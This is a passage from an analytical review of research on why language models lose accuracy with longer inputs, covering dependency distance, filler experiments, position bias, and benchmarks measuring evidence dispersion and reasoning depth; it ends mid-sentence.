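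Wei also gave the grid to a small Transformer with 6,625 parameters. It predicted single steps perfectly, but when it had to apply its own steps repeatedly, it failed on numbers longer than those in training. Distance cannot explain the failure, because the grid makes every dependency local. Wei attributes it to the softmax, which changes the attention weights learned on small grids when the grid has more cells.

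However, Wei reports perfect single-step scores for all the alternative networks, including one that sees only a single cell and cannot know what is arriving from its neighbours. Many of the training grids needed no further change, so a high score may not mean that a network had learned how products and carries move.

The tests of the automaton used random pairs of numbers, only 50 for each length above 16 bits, and random pairs rarely produce long chains of carries. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) showed that such tests can miss failures. One Neural GPU made errors on fewer than 1% of random products of 100-digit decimal numbers. But Neural GPUs failed much more often when a product required many carries, and one could not compute 2 × 2 when each 2 had 99 zeros before it.

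Wei's network is less likely to have this weakness. Under the correct rule, no cell holds more than 3, so only a limited number of neighbourhoods can occur, and short numbers may already contain most of them. The network also rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which probably matters. In *NCPU* (2026), the answers of cellular automata for addition decayed when the automata ran for longer than in training. In three of four models, only 2% to 69% of the answers were still correct at step 256.

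### Distance depends on the representation and the steps allowed

Calling the dependency a "mirage" goes too far, because no representation removes it. Changing 5 × 7 to 4 × 7 changes the top digit of the product from 3 to 2, however the problem is written. The representation and the architecture determine how far information must travel in a single step and how many steps it has to get there. On Wei's grid, the carry needs three steps to cross three places. A Transformer that answers directly must compute the whole chain of carries within its fixed number of layers.

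*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that representation matters, because only the way of writing the numbers changed. It trained Transformers to compute 3*n* + 1 in different bases. In base 6, three times a digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 6. The incoming carry is at most 2, which is too small to change the outgoing carry, so each carry depends on only one digit. In base 8, three times 5 is 15, and an incoming carry of 1 raises it to 16, which changes the outgoing carry. Carries can therefore form long chains in base 8 but not in base 6.

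The Transformers needed fewer training examples in bases divisible by 3. For 5*n* + 1, the easy bases were those divisible by 5, and base 6 became as hard as base 8. The number of examples needed was not consistently related to the length of the input. Longer inputs can even be easier. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a model that learned decimal multiplication only when each digit was written as four bits, which made the inputs four times longer.

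The distance between words in a sentence also depends on how the sentence is represented. "Keys" and "are" are adjacent in the dependency tree, but a Transformer receives the words as a sequence and has to recover the tree before it can use the shorter link.

### Written steps as shorter links

A Transformer can compute in more steps by writing out intermediate results, because it runs through all its layers again for each new token. In the last rows of the 5 × 7 table, each number depends on only two numbers in the row above. A model that writes out the rows can therefore work through the chain of carries in small calculations, using each result to compute the next.

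In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined written steps with position numbers that serve the same purpose as Wei's grid. For 37 × 925, their model writes the products 185, 74 and 333, then the running totals 185, 925 and 34,225. Each token has three position numbers marking its place value and row, so the model can find the digits to combine even though the input is still a line. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, it multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Without written steps, the models failed even at the lengths they had trained on.

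The links become shorter in the sense that each step combines fewer tokens. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this called globality. Roughly, it is the smallest number of input tokens that together give any information about the answer beyond the overall token counts. The parity of *k* marked bits has a globality of *k* when the marked bits make up at most half of the input, because knowing any *k* − 1 of them doesn't help determine whether the total is odd. If the model writes the parity so far after each bit, every step needs only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1.

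Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that writing out intermediate steps affects learning even when a one-layer Transformer can represent the solution with or without them. Without steps, a model of limited size needs a number of training examples that grows exponentially with *k*, the number of bits that determine the parity. With steps, the number grows almost in proportion to the input length. No single input bit correlates with the final parity, so gradient descent has no initial signal to learn from. When the steps are written out, each bit correlates with the next result once the previous one is known. The middle digits of a product may pose a similar problem, although the proof covers only parity.

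Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is small. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about 10 million parameters (not counting the token embeddings) to write out the partial products and then add them, as many as nine at once, in a single step. The models scored between 0% and 8% on multiplication, even though several of them solved every addition and subtraction problem in the test.

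Transformers can also fail when a problem takes more steps than those in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer to follow links around a ring of 24 points, writing down each point it reached. The model failed when it was trained on problems that took 6 steps and tested on problems that took 12, although the inputs were the same size. It succeeded when they let it use only the question and the most recent result at each step, so that every step looked like those in training.

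Written steps can push the linked tokens further apart in the text, and they do not bring them closer. In Deng and colleagues' nine-digit problems, the steps take up 246 tokens and the problem takes up 19, so the end of the written work is far from the original numbers. The extra tokens can also cause softmax dilution. Reciting the relevant passages of a long document before answering likewise adds text to make the final step easier.

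## The same problem posed at different input lengths

Whether reciting passages is worthwhile depends on how much the extra text reduces a model's accuracy. Researchers can measure this by posing the same problem at several input lengths. They keep the evidence and question the same, add irrelevant filler, and check whether accuracy falls.

When a problem is lengthened with filler, the position of the filler affects what the test measures. Filler between the evidence and the question increases both dependency distance and sequence length, while filler before the evidence increases only sequence length. In either place, filler that resembles the evidence also adds interference.

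A study that doesn't pose the same problem at different input lengths can easily mistake the effect of reasoning depth for an effect of length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the inputs at first contained only the facts that a logical proof needed. Longer proofs therefore had longer inputs (the correlation was 0.97), and length accounted for most of the drop in accuracy in a regression. The researchers then asked for proofs of different depths from the same input. Length and depth both lowered accuracy in this test, with similar regression coefficients of −0.54 and −0.36.

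### Exact copies and wrong answers

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question. They used four tasks:

- VarSum lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, here with worked reasoning steps as part of the evidence.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. The text of the exam question is the evidence, and the four options come at the end.
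- HumanEval describes a function and asks for the code.

The evidence came first, then up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, then the question. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted a copy as correct only if it matched exactly.

With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On VarSum, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, and more than two thirds of that loss had occurred by 7,500 tokens. Mistral-7B solved 34.8% of the HumanEval problems without filler and none with 30,000 tokens of it, although its copying improved.

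Llama's rate of exact copies fell from 100% to 83% on VarSum, and Mistral's fell from 97.4% to 68.5% on MMLU, so failed retrieval could explain part of the loss in these two cases.

A model that can copy a text on request may also fail to use it when it has to answer immediately. The MMLU prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that prompting for enough explicit steps fixed some basic failures on long inputs. But missing steps cannot fully explain the problem, because the VarSum prompt asked the models to think step by step and Llama's accuracy still collapsed.

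### Blank, masked and moved filler

Du and colleagues then removed the filler's content by replacing the essays with blank space and, separately, by masking the filler so that the attention calculation skipped it. In another condition, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question. The table gives the percentage points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

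| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked filler between | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
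| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points between columns mean little. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without filler should be the same in every condition, but it ranged from 64.2% to 70.6%.

Masking the filler comes closest to testing distance alone. The softmax then covers only the evidence and the question, as in the short input, so the filler cannot dilute the softmax or cause interference. The only change is that the question's position numbers are 30,000 higher, yet accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points.

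However, a gap of 30,000 empty positions is unlike anything in ordinary training text. Masking also removes tokens that could relay information, as the words between subject and verb do in the French agreement experiments. Llama's HumanEval score fell more with masked filler than with blank space, even though masked filler cannot distract the model. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural input rather than from distance.

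The results in the last column suggest an effect of length rather than distance. There, the evidence is next to the question, so every link within the problem is as short as in the original, yet accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points. On GSM8K and MMLU, Llama lost about as much accuracy as it did with blank space between the evidence and the question, so distance seems to have added nothing. On VarSum and HumanEval, it lost only about half as much as with the blank space, so distance may also have had an effect. Du and colleagues emphasise length, but judging by their figures, both seem to matter, depending on the task.

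### Can unusual position numbers explain both results?

Du and colleagues link the losses to a positional bias that models acquire in training. This is a plausible explanation for the masked condition, because Llama and Mistral use RoPE, and its angles for large distances seldom occur in training. A text of 32,000 tokens contains 31,999 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only 2,000 pairs that are 30,000 apart, and most texts are shorter than that. Training therefore does little to adjust a model for such distances.

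The same explanation works less well when the evidence is next to the question. Blank space before them shifts both equally, so RoPE still encodes the same distance between them. The loss must come from attention to the blank tokens or from the greater distance to any text before them. Masking the blank tokens in this arrangement would distinguish these causes, but Du and colleagues do not report that test.

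### Larger models and longer reasoning

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between evidence and question, with uneven results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100% on VarSum at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o had lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini had gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. On HumanEval, Gemini lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000.

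Claude 3.5's score on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no valid option. The figures reported for Claude 3.5 on VarSum and HumanEval are identical, so one set must be wrong. It is probably the VarSum set, because the reported score of 90.2% matches 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) also found that performance declined unevenly as inputs grew longer on deliberately simple tasks, such as reproducing a series of repeated words. Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer are affected too. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. Each problem stayed intact at the end of the input, so the dependencies within it did not become longer.

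| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

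Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that the plays confused the models. In the reasoning they read, an earlier Qwen model briefly mentioned the extract, dismissed it as irrelevant and went on to the problem. With filler, that model's reasoning was 12.4% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36.1% shorter after it, where the model checked its work.

To test whether the filler caused this, they removed the last 64 tokens of each finished reasoning trace and let the model continue from there with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference came from the filler.

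In repeated runs of two of the models on 30 of the problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, where checking presumably helps most. But shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy much. When a set of difficult science questions came as the second turn of a conversation, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens than when it got the same questions alone, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

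### Reciting the evidence first

If length is part of the problem, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues first asked the model to copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new prompt with only that text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler, so a small part of the gain may be unrelated to length.

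The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. On the harder task it improved from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The method depends on accurate copying, and Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because those models' copying errors lowered accuracy directly.

Deleting the long input is an important part of this repair, because a model that copies passages into its reasoning keeps the original text in the context window and adds to it. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) examined seven models on GSM-Infinite, which consists of arithmetic problems with long inputs, and found lower accuracy where the reasoning repeated more of the input. For two Qwen3.5 models, accuracy was 0% in the group with the most copying, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before answering. Claude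 Opus 4.5 was also less accurate when it copied more, although its reasoning was no longer. Difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since a model that is stuck on a hard problem is likely to return to the text more often.

### Lost in the middle

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answering questions from a set of documents used information near the beginning or end of the input better than information in the middle. If only distance mattered, the models would do worst with information at the beginning, which is furthest from a question at the end.

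*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. A causal model lets every position attend to the first token but only later positions attend to a token in the middle, so early tokens enter more of the vectors that the next layer uses. This advantage grows with each layer. RoPE pulls the other way, because in the paper's analysis the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* within a layer has an upper bound of the form

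$$C\, e^{-c\,(i-j)^2\,\theta_1^2}$$

where θ<sub>1</sub> is the base angle of rotation and *C* and *c* are constants. A larger angle therefore strengthens the preference for nearby tokens, and more layers strengthen the preference for the first ones. Tokens in the middle benefit from neither.

Later results show that the content of the surrounding text can matter more than the problem's position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a whole GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest with other arithmetic problems with solutions, other problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each condition had 50 problems, so differences of about ten points can arise by chance.

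With solved problems as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% when the task was at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8% when it was in the middle. With ordinary prose of the same length, it scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end, so distance cannot explain the drop. Across the five models in the initial test, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem.

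The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, is an exception. Even with prose filler, it lost 29 points in the middle of the input at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000, so weakness in the middle can occur without similar filler.

Filler made of solved problems has largely stopped affecting newer models. At 64,000 tokens, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored within 4 points of their accuracy with the target problem at the end of the input, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro still fell from 100% to 68%. Filler made of unsolved problems lowered the accuracy of all four models by 16 to 56 points across the three lengths tested. One likely reason is that a single unsolved problem stands out among solved ones but not among other unsolved ones.

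Repeating the task at the end of an 8,000-token input brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, this worked fully for only two of the four models tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that repeating the task changes several things at once, including how recently and how often it appears.

Having more documents in the input can also lower accuracy. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) increased the number of documents while keeping the input length and the position of the evidence constant. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for most models, but Qwen2.5 was unaffected.

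### Questions that need several facts

Evidence often consists of several facts, which may be far from each other as well as from the question. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a benchmark that varies the distance between facts. Each input had about 32,000 tokens and ten relevant pieces, such as table rows that matched a query. The spacing had 16 levels, ranging from pieces next to each other to pieces spread evenly over the input, with about 3,600 tokens between neighbours. Later benchmarks measure a similar property, called evidence dispersion.

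On the two retrieval tasks, the share of relevant pieces that the models found fell sharply at first as the pieces moved apart, then more slowly. On code completion, performance varied by 20 to 30% with the spacing. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters greatly reduced the weakness at using information in the middle of the input, but larger models were nearly as sensitive to spacing as smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model did much better when the question came before the table, which let the vectors for each row take the question into account.

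These models date from 2024, and the cause of the spacing effect is uncertain. The table task asks for all matching rows. If ten matching rows are adjacent, a model that finds one can find the other nine by reading on, but if they are spread out, it must search for each one. The decline may therefore come from the number of searches rather than from difficulty linking distant facts.

Filler also seems to do more harm when a question needs several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding unrelated passages. GPT-4.1's score fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several passages, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where each answer is in a single passage.

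Dhara and Sheth suggest that attention to the evidence shrinks in proportion to its share of the input, and that this loss multiplies with each fact a question needs. The evidence's share fell to an eighth, so by this reasoning a question that needs two facts should have become 64 times harder to answer, but accuracy only halved. The design is also flawed because it preserved a single window of up to 256 tokens around the answer, which may not include the other passages that a HotpotQA question needs.

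### Facts that a model can find anywhere

Some models can look up facts almost anywhere in a long input. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) filled prompts with invented drug measurements, such as the binding affinity of one compound for one target, and asked for individual values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly whether the prompt held 10 facts or as many as 7,000. The longest prompt had about 195,000 tokens, or 97.5% of the model's context window. The model also made no errors on 1,000 facts chosen to be easily confused.

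GPT-4o answered no questions correctly when the input contained 3,000 facts, or about 81,000 tokens. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% in one run and 0% in the other four. This pattern looks more like a refusal or a technical limit than a gradual loss of distant information.

Zahn and Chana attribute the difference between their results and those of *Lost in the Middle* to the type of question. Each of their questions names a compound, a target and a type of measurement that together identify exactly one fact, whereas the earlier experiments asked models to find passages on a topic. Their result is strong evidence that distance alone does not stop a good model from finding a fact. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because each answer needs only one lookup. On questions that require combining several facts, accuracy was 31.6% with the facts in the prompt and 78.9% when a database supplied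 them.

### Short dependencies that combine many symbols

Models can also fail when the linked elements are close together. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to identify each player's strategy from a list. Some players reacted only to the opponent's previous move, so the dependency was always one round long. GPT-4.1 identified 70% of these players after 100 rounds but 42% after 1,000. The extra rounds were additional evidence rather than filler, and a simple statistical program identified every player at every length.

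In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made the dependency itself longer. They generated strings of the letters A, B and C from a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next letter depend on a fixed number of preceding letters, known as the order. The order was 1, 2, 4 or 8. The models saw 256 or 2,048 letters and had to continue the string. In half of the conditions, the prompt also contained the rule and its probabilities. One measure of success was how much better the true rule predicts the model's letters than their overall frequencies do:

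$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\bigl[\ln q(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln q_{\text{uni}}(x_t)\bigr]$$

Here *M* is the number of letters the model wrote, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the group of preceding letters that matter, *q* gives the true probabilities and *q*<sub>uni</sub> gives the overall frequencies. A letter whose probability is 0.8 after its context and 1/3 overall adds ln 2.4, or about 0.88. If the other two letters each have a probability of 0.1 after that context, a model that follows the rule averages about 0.46 there, while one that picks letters by their overall frequencies averages about −0.51.

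The gain was often positive for orders 1 to 4 and dropped sharply for most models at order 8. Giving the models a longer string or the rule itself did not help consistently. A simple program that counted which letter followed each context, and used shorter contexts when it had not seen the full one, stayed fairly stable. At order 8, its output was closer to the true probabilities than any language model's.

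A distance of eight letters is trivial for a Transformer, so something other than distance must make the task hard. At order 8 there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible contexts, and a string of 2,048 letters can contain fewer than a third of them. No method can recover the full rule from such a string, which explains some of the models' failure when the prompt doesn't include the rule. When the prompt does include it, a complete table of probabilities has 6,561 rows, many of which differ from one another by a single letter. The model must find the right row for every letter it writes, so this condition also tests whether it can look up an entry among many similar ones in a long input.

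## Benchmarks that measure how widely evidence is spread

Filler experiments control distance well, but their inputs don't much resemble the documents people give to models. In an annual report or a novel, the facts behind an answer may be in one paragraph or spread across five chapters. Token counts don't distinguish these cases, so testing how far a model can reason across a real document also requires measuring how widely the evidence is spread.

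### Scope, dispersion and depth

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, propose three measures to complement length. Suppose a document has *L* tokens, and the passages needed for the answer, the evidence, have *S* tokens in total. Evidence scope is the evidence's share of the document:

$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}$$

Evidence dispersion also depends on the evidence span *H*, which is the number of tokens from the start of the first passage to the end of the last. Dispersion is the share of the document's non-evidence text that lies inside this span:

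$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

For example, a 100,000-token document might contain three 200-token passages of evidence, starting at tokens 10,000, 40,000 and 60,000. The evidence totals 600 tokens, so the scope is 0.6%. The span from token 10,000 to token 60,199 contains 50,200 tokens, of which 49,600 are not evidence. The whole document has 99,400 non-evidence tokens, so the dispersion is 49,600/99,400, or about 0.50.

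Only the outermost passages affect the result. If the middle passage moves from token 40,000 to token 10,500, the dispersion stays at 0.50, although two of the three facts are now almost adjacent. It also stays the same if all three passages move 30,000 tokens closer to a question at the end. Because dispersion is a share of document length, the same three passages in a document of 200,000 tokens have a dispersion of only 0.25. Multiplying dispersion by document length gives the distance in tokens.

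Qin and colleagues define reasoning depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, where each step is a single operation, such as looking up a fact or comparing two values. The question "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?" requires two independent lookups and then a comparison, so its depth is 2. Finding the earliest of ten films would also have a depth of 2, because the lookups can happen in parallel. If the text states the answer outright, the depth is 1.

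### How LURCH selects its questions

Qin and colleagues applied these measures in LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 17 sources, which include company accounts, books, chat histories, code and collections of scientific articles. Each question comes with 32,000 to 256,000 tokens of English text, with a median of 103,000. The evidence usually takes up little of this text, with a median scope of 0.66%. In 11% of the questions, all the evidence is in one block. Among the rest, the median dispersion is 0.39, which at the median length means about 40,000 tokens of other text between the first passage and the last.

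Qin and colleagues dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the document. Where a source did not mark its evidence, they had the same model select passages, which they expanded to whole paragraphs or tables. They then kept such a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly three times from those passages alone. Scope and dispersion may therefore include text that the answer does not need. This check also favours questions that a strong model can easily answer once it has the evidence, which may partly explain why scores on LURCH average about 85%.

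### Effects of one to two points

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, with three answers per question. To separate the measures from one another, Qin and colleagues fitted a regression for the expected score *y* of a model on a question:

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha_{\text{source}} + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k x_k\Bigr)$$

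The function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The two α terms account for differences in difficulty between sources and in ability between models. The four *x* values are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient for scope is −0.21, so raising the logarithm of scope by one standard deviation lowers an expected score of 85% to about 82%.

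The table shows how the predicted score changes when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source and the others stay fixed. In eight of the 17 sources, these two percentiles are the same for depth, so those sources contribute no change to the depth figure. The last column covers the other nine sources.

| Property | Change in score, all sources | Change in score, nine sources where depth varies |
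|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 points | −2.12 points |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 points | −2.72 points |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 points | −0.77 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 points | −3.02 points |

Qin and colleagues find that performance is negatively correlated with scope, dispersion and depth, with fitted effects of one to two points each, or up to three for depth where it varies. The statistical evidence that these effects are not zero is strong. A joint test of the three properties gives a probability of about 4 in 10<sup>15</sup> for a result this extreme if none of them mattered. The abstract calls the properties "strongly" negatively correlated with performance, which describes this evidence better than the size of the effects.

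The three properties also add little to predictions for individual questions. Knowing only a question's source reduces the prediction error by 4.5% compared with guessing the average score. Knowing the source, model and length reduces it by 5.8%, and adding the three properties brings the reduction to 6.4%. Length adds even less, under 0.1 percentage points once source and model are known. Within the range that LURCH covers, the amount and arrangement of the evidence predict a question's difficulty better than document length does, but both are weak predictors.

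Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with more evidence, while the other three models scored lower. The effect of depth ranged from −0.66 points for Qwen3.8-27B to −2.78 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

### Longer inputs and dispersed evidence

Qin and colleagues found that scores fell more with document length when the evidence was dispersed than when it was local. From the 25th to the 75th percentile of document length, scores fell by 1.13 points for local evidence and 2.01 points for dispersed evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.64 points higher on the longer documents when the evidence was local and 0.85 points lower when it was dispersed. The paper's abstract calls the decline for dispersed evidence sharp, which again overstates a loss of two points.

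Dispersion is measured relative to document length, which may explain why length and spread interact. At a dispersion of 0.5, about 50,000 tokens separate the outermost facts in a 100,000-token document, and about 100,000 tokens separate them in a 200,000-token document. When the evidence is local, a longer document only adds text around it. This would produce the interaction if the number of tokens between the facts mattered as well as the total. As with LongPiBench, the number of separate searches could also explain it, if longer documents make each search harder.

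Scope interacted with length in a similar way, with a loss of 0.75 points when there was little evidence and 1.64 points when there was much. Since questions with more evidence also tend to have more dispersed evidence, the two interactions may partly reflect the same effect. The interaction with depth was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Why these are associations

Du and colleagues moved and padded the same problems, but each LURCH question has only one document and one arrangement of facts, so the regression compares different questions. It controls for source, but questions from the same source still differ in other ways. Questions with widely dispersed evidence may well require counting or ranking, which models could find hard even if all the facts were close together.

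The 229 questions with both high dispersion and high depth scored 8.0 points below the average for their source and model, the lowest of any combination of dispersion and depth. But 62% of them came from SciTrek, whose questions require counting, sorting and comparing across several scientific articles. Among questions with high dispersion, those with high depth scored 6.7 points below those with low depth. Excluding SciTrek shrinks this gap to 0.8 points.

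The depth figures are uncertain too. Qin and colleagues had two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, reconstruct the steps from the evidence to the known answer. The models assigned the same depth to 65.6% of the questions and seldom differed by more than one step, but the rank correlation between their depths was only 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two people checked 20 questions on which the models disagreed. One found both versions acceptable in 18 cases, while the other preferred Gemini's in 14 and GPT's in 3. The study used only Gemini's versions. Random errors in a measure usually shrink its estimated effect, so the true link between depth and accuracy may be somewhat stronger than it appears in the table.

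Accuracy can fall with the distance to the evidence in a full record even when the model sees only a short part of it. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions about simulated patient histories averaging about 35,000 tokens. In one condition, the models saw only the excerpts that most resembled the question, up to 7,000 tokens, selected by a search program. Three of the four models were still less accurate when the evidence came from further back in the history. The excerpts were all close to the question, so something else must explain the decline. Large distances occur only in long histories, where the search program has more excerpts to choose from, and questions about older events may be harder.

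Two of these models had context windows that could hold the whole history. On questions that the history could answer, they did about as well with all of it as with the excerpts (63.3% against 64.3% for GLM-4, and 52.1% against 51.5% for Llama 3.2). On questions with a false premise, where the right response is that the records do not support the premise, using the whole history instead of the excerpts roughly halved their accuracy, from 23.1% to 12.2% for GLM-4 and from 27.3% to 12.9% for Llama 3.2. Noticing that something is missing requires ruling out the entire record rather than finding one passage in it.

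### The same decoys, scattered or clustered

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, tested the effect of a text's arrangement directly by keeping the answer and the length fixed. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, roughly 128,000 tokens, and asked them to find the only five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. In a harder version, the list also contained eight decoys, runs of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. With ordinary words, "bakery, candle, dinner, eagle, forest" would be a correct run and "bakery, dinner, candle, eagle, forest" a decoy. Jain and Velingker either scattered the decoys over the list or placed them all near the correct run. The table gives the share of 100 lists that each model solved at a high reasoning setting.

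| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys, scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys, near the correct run | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| No decoys, find the longest sorted run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

In both versions with decoys, the correct answer is a single block of five strings. By Qin and colleagues' definitions, the two versions therefore have zero dispersion, the same scope and the same number of steps. These measures describe the evidence but not the text that competes with it, so two questions could get the same LURCH difficulty rating when a model almost always solves one and almost never solves the other.

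Clustering decoys also helps, so the contrast does not prove that scattering them is harmful in itself. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with clustered decoys than with none. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted runs stands out from the random strings, so the model can tell where to look. Scattered decoys also had a weaker effect when words from real documents replaced the random strings. With those words, Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the tasks without decoys, 49% with scattered ones and 93% with clustered ones.

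Part of the difficulty comes from the limit on output, which was 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, for the results in the table. Most failures came from reaching that limit. Raising it to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's accuracy on lists without decoys from 62% to 92%. However, its accuracy dropped to 10% when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that the list held about 60,000 of them in the same number of tokens. The number of places to check therefore matters too. In the wrong answers, the first string was never the correct one, so the models had failed to find the run rather than to copy it.

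### Losing confidence with each hop

Reasoning depth in LURCH is correlated with many other features of a question. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated reasoning problems to control the number of steps. The problems test defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that later evidence can overturn. For example, a model might be told that a Zibber is a kind of Atool, that an Atool is a kind of Deraw and that Deraws are heavy. It should conclude that a Zibber is heavy, until an update states that Atools are not heavy. The names are invented, so the model cannot rely on what it already knows.

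In one set of problems, the categories form a branching tree. Sadhu and colleagues counted the hops between the node an update concerns and the node the question concerns. They measured how the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had changed since the start of the conversation. More hops require the model to combine more of the rules given earlier, but they don't move the new fact further away in the text, because each update comes directly before the question.

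Five of the nine models lost confidence in the correct answer with each hop:

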